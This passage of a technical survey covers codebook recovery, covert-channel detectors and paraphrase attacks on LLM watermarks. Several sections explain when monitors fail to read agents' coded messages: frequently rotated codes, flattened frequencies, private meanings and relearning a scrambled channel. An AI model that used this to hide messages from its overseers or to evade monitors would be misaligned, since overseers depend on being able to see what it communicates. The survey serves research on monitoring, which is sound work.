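| Race | 6 | At least 60% of patients in 69.5% of hospitals |
| Length of stay | 365 | At least 83% of patients in 50% of hospitals |
| Main diagnostic category | 25 | At least 40% of patients in 27.5% of hospitals |
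| Age | 125 | At least 10% of patients in 84.5% of hospitals |

Recovering relabeled values depends less on how many possible values there are than on how far apart their frequencies are. Length of stay has 365 values, but most patients stay only a few days, so identifying a few common values recovers most of the records. Ages are harder to recover because many have nearly the same frequency, so sampling noise easily changes their ranks.

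When values have similar frequencies, an analyst can use another relation between them to tell them apart. Some databases use encryption that preserves order, so that a higher age always has a higher ciphertext. Using both order and frequency, Naveed and colleagues recovered the ages of at least 99% of patients in 82.5% of the hospitals. An arbitrary codebook would destroy this numerical order, but it leaves the sequence of words in a message intact, which gives the analyst similar help.

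### Aligning words and embeddings

Word embeddings can capture such relations in a form that an analyst can compare across languages. Methods that learn embeddings from which words appear near each other don't use the words' spelling. If a sender replaced each word in a large collection of texts with its own code word, training on the coded texts would therefore produce essentially the same geometry with different labels. An analyst could then compare that geometry with the geometry of ordinary English to work out which English word each code word stands for.

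Real languages have similar enough geometries that researchers have translated words between them without any parallel text, even though the languages are not exact relabelings of each other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) caution that this earlier work typically relied on vocabularies that overlap across languages. They attempted the harder task of translating embeddings of whole passages between different encoders, without paired examples or access to the unknown encoder.

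Their method, vec2vec, trains a neural network on a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different texts. The network maps both sets into a shared space and from there into either original space. Training rewards it for three things:

- The translated vectors should be statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the target space.
- Translating a vector there and back should return it to where it started.
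- The similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation.

The same pairwise similarities that leave CKA blind to rotation give vec2vec clues to how two spaces fit together.

Jha and colleagues then translated vectors of new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the target space was the vector of the same text. It was in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on which of the 20 directions between five text encoders they tested, while guessing would almost never succeed. Some encoders were so similar that comparing their vectors directly, without translation, worked about as well, so the dissimilar pairs are better evidence.

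Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. In one direction, it was 92% with a million vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy also varied much more on medical records, from 1% to 100% depending on the encoders, and was at most 72% when translating to or from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

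These results go beyond relabeling, because a codebook preserves relations by definition, while two separately trained encoders need not have similar geometries. The similarity found here helps an analyst facing an unfamiliar encoder, but it is not guaranteed for an encoder designed to be different.

### Language models as codebreakers

Language models have learned many regularities of language, but they did poorly on cipher tests in 2025 and early 2026. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on nine ciphers, with examples and an improved prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decrypted 2.88% of the messages correctly, and Mixtral-8x22B decrypted 0.51%. Qwen did best on Rot13, a well-known cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, where it decrypted 12.6%. Models generally did better on texts with familiar structure, which suggests that they were producing plausible language instead of consistently applying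 the cipher's rule. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) also concludes that models could decrypt messages encrypted with methods common in their training data, but not those encrypted with arbitrary substitutions.

*Rashid* (2026) gave a model text in several languages, enciphered with an unknown substitution, and asked it to identify the language and decipher the text. The model consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, but often identified Polish correctly. The paper concludes that language models were far from able to solve such ciphers when they didn't know the language, even with explicit instructions. By Shannon's formula, not knowing the language should add only a few letters to the amount of text needed, so the model had enough evidence but failed to use it.

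Monitors may be able to do more than these results show. The newest result is from March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the models available at the end of that year. A model that can run code can also use an ordinary cipher-solving program, which can easily solve a simple substitution cipher in a known language from a few hundred letters. To find out whether a monitor can recover codebooks, an operator would need to test the whole system, including its tools.

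### When recovery fails

An analyst can't recover a codebook without enough text under the same code, counted across all messages. Changing codes often can keep that total small. If the same codes return, as they did in Friedman's cipher, an analyst may be able to pool many short pieces. But if a new, unrelated code always replaces the old one before the text reaches the old code's unicity distance, each piece may keep several possible readings, however many pieces the analyst collects.

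If two meanings are statistically symmetric, even unlimited text cannot tell them apart. The earlier four-letter source with independent letters has a redundancy of 0.14 bits per letter, and its key has log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, so the formula gives a unicity distance of about 33 letters. But no amount of text shows which of two symbols is B and which is C. If the source instead emits D only after B, the redundancy rises to 0.37 bits per letter, the formula gives about 13 letters, and B and C become distinguishable.

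Shannon proves more generally that an analyst learns nothing about the key, from any amount of text, if and only if switching between any two codebooks leaves the probability of every message unchanged. Named n-gram counts of every length fail to detect a relabeling under the same condition. A monitor that is blind to a relabeling for this reason can't undo it by codebreaking either.

Flattening the frequencies also removes much of the evidence. A one-to-many code can do this by making every signal equally common, and designers of encrypted databases do it deliberately. *Frequency-hiding Dependency-preserving Encryption for Outsourced Databases* (2016) measures its scheme's protection against an attacker who knows the exact frequency of every original value. Patterns in the order of the symbols may remain, but if all symbols are equally likely and independent, the redundancy is zero and the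 unicity distance is infinite.

The analyst also needs a suitable reference. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (2019) notes that the success of frequency analysis depends heavily on how accurately the available information describes the data. When Naveed and colleagues used records from Texas as their reference, recovery of race and diagnostic category fell slightly, probably because of regional differences. According to Shannon, small errors matter less because only extreme ones greatly change how much text an analyst needs. He gives an intercepted conversation between Martian invaders as a hopeless case, because nobody could say which messages were likely.

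Private meanings can create the same problem on a smaller scale. If two people invent a word for something only they know about, no public text contains a counterpart to align it with. The surrounding words may still show whether it refers to a person, a place or a product, but they may not show which one. Some monitors use the same kind of context to find criminal jargon. Statistics alone could hardly have identified particular warships from Velvalee Dickinson's few letters about doll repairs.

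### Relearning a scrambled channel

An overseer who can't read a code might try to disrupt it by randomly renaming the symbols two agents exchange. A one-to-one renaming preserves the relations between symbols, as a codebook does, so the receiver may be able to learn the new names.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, used such scrambling to train agents that could communicate with partners they had never met. Their game has three meanings and five symbols. A teacher and a student first see each meaning once, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher alone then sees one of the meanings again and sends a symbol, from which the student must identify the meaning. During training, the channel applied the same random permutation of the five symbols throughout a round and a new one in the next round.

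Six agents trained separately in this way, then played in 30 pairings of agents that hadn't trained together. The student identified the meaning 96% of the time on average, compared with 39% without scrambling during training and 33% expected from guessing. The students had learned to pick up whatever code a round began with. The teachers didn't have to adapt, because a teacher that always uses the same symbol for each meaning stays consistent under any fixed permutation.

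Scrambling is therefore a weak defense if the agents have practiced under it and can see examples of the new code. Cope and Schoots gave their agents both. Every round began with a demonstration of each meaning, so the students didn't have to infer the permutation from frequencies, as a codebreaker would. Agents that meet a scrambled channel for the first time, with no demonstrations, might do much worse.

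Renaming the symbols differently for every signal would stop the students from relearning the code, because a symbol would then carry no information about what the teacher sent. It would also destroy any legitimate message in those symbols. The overseer may do better to monitor the demonstrations than to rename the symbols, since a monitor can learn the code from the demonstrations just as the students do.

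## Experiments on network traffic

A network monitor can apply the statistics from the proofs to a packet's payload (the data it carries) and to its timing. Experiments on both confirm the predicted blind spots. They also show that ordinary traffic can vary so much that a monitor misses changes it could detect in principle.

### A profile of byte frequencies

A byte has 256 possible values, so the histogram of a payload has 256 entries. PAYL, a monitor that Wang and Stolfo introduced in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* in 2004, learns from normal traffic the mean frequency mᵢ of each byte value and its standard deviation σᵢ. It keeps separate profiles for different services, such as web and email, and for different payload lengths, because long payloads more often contain pictures or programs. A new payload with frequencies xᵢ then has a distance from the profile of

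d = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (σᵢ + α),

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold. With α = 0.001, a rise of 3 percentage points in one byte's frequency adds about 2.7 to the distance if that frequency normally varies by 1 point. If it normally varies by only 0.1 points, the same rise adds 15.

PAYL's profile stores the mean and standard deviation of each byte value's frequency, so PAYL can detect when a common value is swapped with a rare one. Swapping two values with the same mean and standard deviation does not change the distance d. Neither does reordering the bytes within a payload, because byte counts don't depend on order.

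Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded from a simulated network in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors. PAYL detected 57 of 97 attacks (58.8%) with a false-positive rate below 1% for each service. It did well on web requests and file transfers, but worse on email and remote logins, where ordinary content varies more. One attack, a fake email linking to a malicious website with a normal-looking address, was hard to detect because the harm was in the message's meaning and its bytes were unremarkable.

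In a second test, on a university department's web server, PAYL learned its profile from August traffic and flagged 1.3% of packets in September. When it learned from the September traffic instead, it flagged 0.09%. Much of the difference came from PDF files that applicants uploaded in September, which the August profile didn't include.

### Replies to byte substitution

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) showed in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* that reversible byte substitution can bring attack traffic within the normal profile of a byte-frequency monitor. One response is to examine longer sequences, as Wang, Parekh and Stolfo did in *Anagram*, a successor to PAYL that uses n-grams of several bytes. There are about a trillion possible 5-grams, but a packet contains only a thousand or so, far too few to estimate their frequencies. Anagram therefore records only which n-grams occur in normal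 traffic and scores a packet by the share of its n-grams that are new.

Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of web traffic and tested it on the next 72 hours and on a small collection of worms and other attacks. When set to catch every attack, the 5-gram version raised false alarms on 0.006% of packets, and a version that used the frequencies of the same 5-grams raised them on 0.089%. With 3-grams, the corresponding rates were 0.021% and 30%, because all the 3-grams in one attack were fairly common in normal packets.

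Anagram's gain comes with a loss of sensitivity, because a change in how often familiar n-grams occur can alter PAYL's distance but not Anagram's score. By Mahran's join criterion, each monitor could therefore add something to the other.

Anagram can also use a secret random mask to divide each packet into two parts, score them separately and keep the higher score. A sender who knows what normal traffic looks like still doesn't know which bytes Anagram will score together. The mask keeps runs of at least ten bytes intact so that most n-grams survive. Over ten random masks, the average false-positive rate was similar to that for whole packets, although it varied considerably for short n-grams. The secrecy helps only if the sender's imitation is imperfect, because traffic with exactly the same distribution as normal packets also matches their distribution in every part of the packet.

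Another defense is to combine several models. In *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, Perdisci, Gu and Lee counted pairs of bytes separated by a fixed gap of 0 to 10 bytes. They trained one classifier for each of the eleven gaps to draw a boundary around normal traffic, then combined the classifiers by majority vote. They measured false alarms on four days of web requests and detection on 18 attacks, one of which used byte substitution.

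| Monitor | False-positive rate when it detected 17 attacks | False-positive rate needed for all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.02% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 0.02% | More than 11.25% |
| Eleven classifiers | 0.004% | At most 0.49% |

The substitution attack was designed for the version of PAYL with adjacent pairs, so the table doesn't show how well the eleven classifiers would perform against an attack designed for them. One single classifier that Perdisci and colleagues tested also detected all 18 attacks, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, lower than the ensemble needed. The main argument for the ensemble is therefore that a sender would have to match many models at once. But the majority vote discards an anomaly that only five of the eleven classifiers detect. In *McPAD*, Ariu and Giacinto (2009) tested a similar ensemble on more advanced attacks of this kind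 and reported a relatively high detection rate at a low false-positive rate, but only in some cases.

Defenders can also analyze what the bytes do. Wang and colleagues describe SigFree, which translates a request into machine instructions and flags it if it contains enough working code. They also propose a shadow server, an instrumented copy of the real server that executes suspicious requests safely. A shadow server can observe the original effect of a request whose bytes were substituted, because the receiving program reverses the substitution.

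The shadow server is slow, so Wang and colleagues propose using Anagram to choose which requests to send there. With the lowest possible threshold, Anagram flags 10% to 25% of packets, which is too many for human analysts but perhaps not for a second machine. If the shadow server takes 20% longer per request, sending it 5% of the traffic raises the average delay by 1%. The Anagram paper gives about 10% as the share of traffic that would cause this increase, but its own formula gives 5%.

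### Four timing channels and four tests

A message in the timing of packets can leave every payload unchanged, so payload monitors are blind to it. Gianvecchio and Wang, in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, compared four tests that use only the delays between packets. They applied them to four covert channels from earlier research:

- The on–off channel sends a packet in a time slot for a 1 and stays silent for a 0.
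- The replay channel takes its delays from a recording of real traffic, choosing a short delay for one bit value and a long delay for the other.
- The model-based channel generates delays from a mathematical curve fitted to real traffic, and refits the curve every 100 packets.
- JitterBug is a device in a keyboard that slightly delays keystrokes, and thereby the packets of a remote login session, to leak what the user types.

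Their earlier paper, *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (2007), did not include the model-based channel.

Two of the tests examine the shape of the traffic, meaning the distribution of delays regardless of order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the sample's delays with those of normal traffic. The entropy test sorts delays into 65,536 bins, with boundaries that give each bin an equal share of normal traffic. Delays distributed differently from normal traffic usually fill the bins less evenly, which lowers the entropy. Because the boundaries act as a stored reference, the test can detect changes that an entropy without a reference would miss.

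The other two tests examine regularity, or how delays relate to one another over time. The older one, called the regularity test, divides a sample into sets of 100 packets and measures how much the spread of the delays changes from set to set. Real traffic tends to alternate between calm and erratic periods, while a fixed code keeps a steady spread.

The newer test is corrected conditional entropy. It sorts delays into only five bins and measures how uncertain the next bin is, given the preceding ones. In a finite sample, most long patterns occur only once, so the next bin seems perfectly predictable even if the delays are random. To correct for this, the test computes

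CCE(m) = H(X_m | X₁, …, X_{m−1}) + u_m · H(X₁),

where H is entropy, X₁ to X_m are the bins of m consecutive delays, and u_m is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once. As m grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The test takes the smallest value as its reading.

Gianvecchio and Wang ran each test on 100 samples of 2,000 packets from each channel and on the same number of normal samples. They used web traffic for the first three channels and remote logins for JitterBug. They set each threshold on separate training traffic, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.01. The table gives the resulting detection and false-positive rates.

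| | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Regularity | Entropy | Corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On–off channel | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replay channel | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Model-based channel | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| JitterBug | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| False positives, web | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| False positives, remote login | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

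The two entropy-based tests together detect every channel, but their combined false-positive rate would be higher than it appears from the table. Gianvecchio and Wang flagged unusually high entropy and low conditional entropy for the model-based channel, but unusually low entropy and high conditional entropy for the others. An operator who doesn't know which channel to expect would have to flag all four deviations, which could bring the false-positive rate on web traffic to about 3%. These rates are also imprecise, since a rate of 0.01 is one sample out of 100.

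### Why each test misses what it misses

The replay channel reuses real delays, so their distribution stays the same. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov and entropy readings matched those for normal traffic to three decimal places. As far as 100 samples can show, both tests are blind to replay.

Replay does destroy patterns in the order of the delays, because the message now determines that order. Ordinary web traffic has such patterns, including bursts, in which one short delay follows another. Its corrected conditional entropy averaged 1.96 bits, while five equally likely bins in random order would give log₂ 5, or about 2.32. The replay channel averaged 2.22 bits, and its readings didn't overlap with those of normal traffic. If normal delays were independent, there would be no patterns to destroy, and a version of this channel with encrypted messages would be computationally secure.

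JitterBug, by contrast, keeps the user's keystrokes in order and delays them by at most 20 milliseconds, or about 10 on average. In normal remote logins, the boundaries between the five bins are at about 32, 88, 160 and 305 milliseconds, so such a small delay rarely moves a keystroke into another bin. The average corrected conditional entropy rises only from 1.78 to 1.84 bits, while the standard deviation in normal traffic is about 0.26.

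The added delays change the distribution at a fine scale. The entropy test's average reading fell from 10.66 to 8.20 bits, as if the delays had been spread evenly over about 290 bins instead of 1,620. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed this because it measures only the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. JitterBug makes many small changes throughout the distribution, none of which produces a gap that stands out from the normal variation between users.

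The model-based channel imperfectly imitates both shape and order. Its delays fill the 65,536 bins slightly more evenly than real delays do, which the entropy test detected in 55% of samples. Because the channel keeps the same curve for 100 packets at a time, a burst in the original traffic produces a long run of mostly short delays. This makes the channel's delays too predictable, and their corrected conditional entropy averaged only 1.16 bits.

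The regularity test fails for a different reason. It isn't blind to replay, since the replay channel had an average reading of 7.8, compared with 35.7 for normal web traffic. But readings for normal traffic vary widely, with a standard deviation of 36.6. The formula divides by the spread of delays in each set of 100 packets, so a single set with nearly equal delays can produce a huge reading, and many normal samples contain no such set. To keep false alarms near 1%, Gianvecchio and Wang had to set the threshold at 0.41, far below most readings for the replay channel.

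As with letters, both entropy-based tests are blind to a relabeling that exchanges whole bins consistently throughout a sample.

### Sample size and the cost to the sender

The tests need long samples. The entropy test detected JitterBug poorly with fewer than 1,600 delays. Corrected conditional entropy detected nearly all replay samples with more than 700 delays but did much worse with fewer. Its detection rate for the model-based channel fell from 1.00 with 2,200 delays to 0.27 with 500.

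Waiting for a long sample gives the sender time to communicate. In the remote logins, the average delay between packets was about 1.26 seconds, so 2,000 delays take about 42 minutes. A channel that carries one bit per delay could leak up to 250 bytes in that time, enough for several passwords. JitterBug would leak less because it repeats its message to protect against errors.

To avoid both entropy-based tests, a sender must preserve more of the original order and disturb the delays less, which reduces the number of bits it can transmit. With fewer repetitions, the message may also not arrive intact. The monitor can respond to subtler changes by collecting longer samples. Gianvecchio and Wang leave open whether a channel that avoided both tests would be practical.

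### Learned detectors

Later researchers have mostly trained classifiers on examples of covert traffic instead of choosing a test and a threshold by hand. This works best when the sender uses a channel from the training examples. Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, trained decision trees on eight published channels and real traffic from an internet backbone. On new examples of the same eight channels, the detection rate was 95.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.14%. When they added two channels that were absent from the training data, the detection rate fell to 84.1% and the false-positive rate rose to 0.21%. In a version with fewer features, those two channels accounted for nearly two thirds of all misses.

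Iglesias Vázquez and colleagues also tried outlier detectors, which need no examples of covert traffic. Three that flag points in sparsely populated regions did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.62, apparently because covert flows lie in regions that normal traffic also occupies. A histogram-based method reached an AUC of 0.96, but when the researchers took as many of its top-ranked flows as there were covert flows, only 28% were covert. Covert flows were so outnumbered that a small share of the normal flows filled most of the top ranks.

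Recent studies report that neural networks outperform older methods on the same data. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Covert Timing Channel Detection*, Al-Eidi (2026) converts sequences of delays into images and classifies them with a network of the kind used for photographs. The data consisted of 3,000 normal and 3,000 covert sequences. The covert sequences all used one simple code, in which a 20-millisecond delay means 1 and a delay of 10 milliseconds or less means 0. Al-Eidi reports a detection rate of 96.0% and an accuracy of 96.8%. The precision of 97.1% implies a false-positive rate of about 3%, roughly twenty times that of the 2017 decision trees on familiar channels.

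The paper's reported accuracy of 96.8% is incompatible with its significance test, in which the neural network is correct on only 680 of the 1,200 test sequences, or 57%. The comparison with older methods is also hard to interpret. An entropy-based detector reached an accuracy of only 81.3%, although Gianvecchio and Wang's entropy tests caught every sample of their simplest channel, so the baseline may have been weak. Al-Eidi acknowledges that the neural network still needs testing on other computer networks and on unfamiliar channels.

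Darwish, Al-Eidi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on covert timing channels with English, Arabic and Chinese data in *LinguTimeX a Framework for Multilingual CTC Detection*. The DeepForest detector reached F1 scores of 86% to 87%, and two types of neural network consistently did better. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but doesn't determine the false-positive rate. On data with equal numbers of normal and covert sequences, a detector with 90% precision and a 90% detection rate would flag one normal sequence in ten.

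Such rates are far too high for a busy network. In the scenario that *Tracing the Chain* (2026) describes, a monitor examines a million pairs of connections an hour to find ten in which an intruder is relaying traffic through an intermediate computer. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms an hour. The study's learned detector, ESPRESSO, compares the timing of the two connections in each pair. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it detected 71% of relayed connections in encrypted login traffic and 79% in mixed traffic. In the scenario, it would raise seven or eight correct alarms an hour and about ten false ones.

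ESPRESSO has an advantage over a monitor that looks for covert timing in a single stream, because it can compare each connection with another that should match it. But it relies heavily on timing, and its performance dropped sharply when the delays changed a lot, as they do in traffic tunneled through the Domain Name System (DNS).

In the broadest recent evaluation, *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, Li and Song (2026) tested existing detectors on different applications and on channels that use packet sizes as well as timing. The results suggest that machine learning has not solved the problem of varied traffic. The detectors either had high false-positive rates on normal traffic or failed to detect some kinds of channel. They also needed long samples, which made small leaks hard to find.

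Li and Song therefore recommend disrupting covert channels as well as trying to detect them, which makes the monitor an active warden. Their system, Covadis, learns to alter packets so that less of a hidden message gets through. It reduced the mutual information between the sent and received messages by an average of 62.1% for timing channels, with 35.7% overhead, and by 67.7% for size channels, with 40.3% overhead. Covadis doesn't need to identify the code first, but part of the overhead falls on normal users, and over a third of the information in the timing channels still reaches the receiver.

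## Experiments on watermarks and detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text, unlike a monitor for covert packet timing, needs to give the same result after someone rewords the text. People reword text for innocent reasons as well as to hide its origin. In many experiments, rewording changes the result, even when the company that runs the model has watermarked the text.

### A green-list watermark

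A provider can leave a statistical mark in text while the model generates it. Researchers still use the design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) as a standard of comparison. It produces each token in four steps:

1. A program computes a hash of the preceding token, usually together with a secret key. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
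2. The hash determines a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program raises the model's scores for all green tokens by the same amount, which makes them more probable.
4. The program draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

When one token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the adjustment rarely changes which token is chosen. It has the most effect when many tokens are plausible.

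The detector doesn't need the model. It recomputes the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and g the number of green ones. A writer who doesn't know the lists uses about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

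Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 100 green ones. The number expected by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 8.2. If rewriting removes 70% of the excess, 65 green tokens remain and z falls to about 2.4, below the threshold. The weakened mark could still be detected in a longer text. With the same share of green tokens, a text of about 530 tokens would reach the threshold, because the excess grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

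Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested 200-token texts from a small model, OPT-1.3B, with half the vocabulary green. At a threshold of 4, the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable, including passages the model had memorized.

Each green list depends on the preceding token, so one substitution affects two positions. If someone changes "the train is late today" to "the train is delayed today", the detector checks whether "delayed" is on the green list for "is" and whether "today" is on the list for "delayed", although the model chose "today" from the list for "late". Either word would now be green only by chance. If a rewriter replaces a random share r of the tokens, a share (1 − r)² of the adjacent pairs stays intact, so removing 70% of the excess green tokens requires replacing about 45% of all tokens.

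*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) points out that real paraphrases leave some passages nearly intact and change others heavily, while z depends only on the total count. Suppose the 65 green tokens include 30 in an untouched passage of 60 tokens. Then z is about 4.5 for that passage but 2.4 for the whole text. A detector that examines passages separately can find the watermark, but it has more chances of a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold.

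### What each design tolerates

The Unigram watermark uses the same green list at every position, so replacing one word affects the detector's count only at that position. The detector is in effect a histogram with two bins, green and not green. The fixed list makes the watermark more robust to edits but easier to discover, because the same words become more common throughout the text. Anyone who compares enough watermarked text with ordinary text can estimate which words are green. If the list depended on several preceding tokens, an observer would have to learn a separate list for each combination, but each substitution would affect more positions.

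The table shows the effect of replacing 21% of tokens at random, assuming that each mark starts with the same 100 green tokens out of 200 and that replacements are green only by chance.

| The green list depends on | Undisturbed positions | z after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed list) | 79% | 6.5 |
| One preceding token | 62% | 5.1 |
| Four preceding tokens | 31% | 2.5 |

Google's SynthID-Text also uses the four preceding tokens, but it doesn't change the model's scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them up. A function of the key and the four preceding tokens gives each candidate a random-looking value of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins each pair, with ties broken at random,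 and the winners compete again under a new function until one token is left. The detector averages the values of the text's tokens over all rounds.

In a single round between two candidates, the winner's expected score is 1/2 + (1 − c)/4, where c, the collision probability, is the chance that both candidates are the same token. For the four-letter source used earlier, c is 0.295 and the expected score is about 0.68. If the model is certain of the next token, c is 1 and the score stays at 0.5, so there is no watermark to detect.

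In its standard setting, the SynthID-Text watermark leaves the probability of any single response unchanged when averaged over all keys. A reader without the key therefore has no practical way to detect the mark in one response, by the same reasoning as for perfectly secure steganography. Over many responses, the mark somewhat reduces variety. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no significant difference in how often users rated them good or bad. They acknowledge that edits and paraphrases weaken the mark, but add that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly.

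An earlier design takes its random numbers from a long sequence that depends on the key but not on the preceding tokens. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, so it can tolerate insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with two models that simply continue a text, 35 tokens were enough to detect the mark reliably at a false-positive rate of 1%, even after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. With Alpaca-7B, which follows instructions and gives more predictable answers, the detector found the mark in only about a quarter of responses, and some automated paraphrases weakened it further.

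Other designs tie the mark to meaning. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. A watermark called SIR chooses which tokens to favor based on the meaning of the preceding text. Paraphrasing that text leaves the choice much the same, but a synonym for a favored token may not be favored. The paper's own design also gives tokens with similar meanings similar scores, so synonyms and translations are more likely to preserve the mark.

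SemStamp watermarks whole sentences. *SemTrace* (2026) explains that SemStamp divides the space of sentence embeddings into regions and generates sentences until one falls in a region selected by the key. A reworded sentence keeps the watermark if its embedding stays in the same region. But paraphrasing a whole text can split or merge sentences, which changes the units that the detector scores. *AliMark* (2026) proposes trying several ways of dividing and aligning the text and keeping the highest z-score. This also raises the scores of unmarked text, so the threshold has to rise with the number of attempts.

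Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 to detect AI-written text by retrieval, which needs no watermark. The provider stores every output and searches the collection for a match to the text being checked. A rewrite usually keeps many unusual words, such as names, so a search engine can still find the original. Dathathri and colleagues object that storing all interactions with the model raises privacy concerns. Retrieval, like watermarking, also detects only the output of providers that take part.

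### Paraphrase tests of watermarks

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan reported poor results for three watermark designs, but the watermarks were weak even before paraphrasing. They generated 30 texts with each watermark and had a small language model paraphrase each text up to 15 times, keeping only paraphrases with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.75. The detection threshold for both green-list watermarks was z = 4.

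| | Green list from preceding token | Fixed green list | SynthID-Text (open version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected before paraphrasing | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts still detected | 0 of 100 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 59 |
| False positives on paraphrased human text | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

These detectors missed at least 70% of watermarked texts even before paraphrasing, compared with 1.6% in the original green-list experiment. The paraphrases also come from very few texts. For example, all 41 for the fixed list are versions of five originals. The test shows that a watermark can fail badly in a plausible setup, but it doesn't measure how well a strong watermark survives paraphrasing.

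*Watermark under Fire* (2024) is a much broader study, testing watermarks with three language models and five datasets at a false-positive rate of 1%. According to Tamim and Khan, moderate paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced the rate for every watermark tested to below 30%. The results depended strongly on the model that wrote the text. Under the same attack, the detection rate for the green-list watermark was 85.8% with OPT-1.3B and 33.4% with Llama 3.

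Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, who designed the green-list mark, had reached a more favorable conclusion in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, rewrite marked texts. The AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that originally had 600. The detector could still find the mark because paraphrases tend to reuse words and phrases from the original.

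Even with these figures, a detector may miss most marked text. If the scores of marked and unmarked text are both bell-shaped with the same spread, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of about 20% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.9 to about 30%. The difference between the two studies' results may therefore be due more to how they measure the mark's survival than to how much of it survives.

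Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that detectors should be judged by how much text they need. They asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. The students weakened it more than either paraphrasing model did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Needing that much text makes the detector useful for long reports but not for short messages.

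The same study compared watermarking with retrieval. Retrieval did as well as watermarking or better on texts that GPT-3.5 or DIPPER had completely rewritten. Watermarking did better when a person had inserted passages from the model into a longer human text. The human passages make the document less similar to the stored output, but a watermark detector can search for the marked part.

### Whether any watermark can survive

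*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can survive every attack that preserves quality, provided two assumptions hold. First, the attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

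The attacker makes one change after another and rejects any that lower the text's quality. Eventually the text is a random sample from the good answers, and its distribution no longer depends on the original text or the key. The detector then flags it as often as it flags unmarked texts of the same kind, so it is blind to the watermark. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need to know how it works.

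This attack is broader than relabeling because the final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an attacker who wants an essay only needs one that would get the same grade. A watermark could therefore survive every faithful paraphrase and still be removed by the attack in the theorem. An attacker who needs particular facts or instructions has fewer acceptable texts to choose from.

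Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on news texts from Llama 2. Their attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the fixed-list watermark and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues. A threshold of about 1.6 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The altered texts were only slightly worse in GPT-4's ratings, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but these averages cover only successful attacks.

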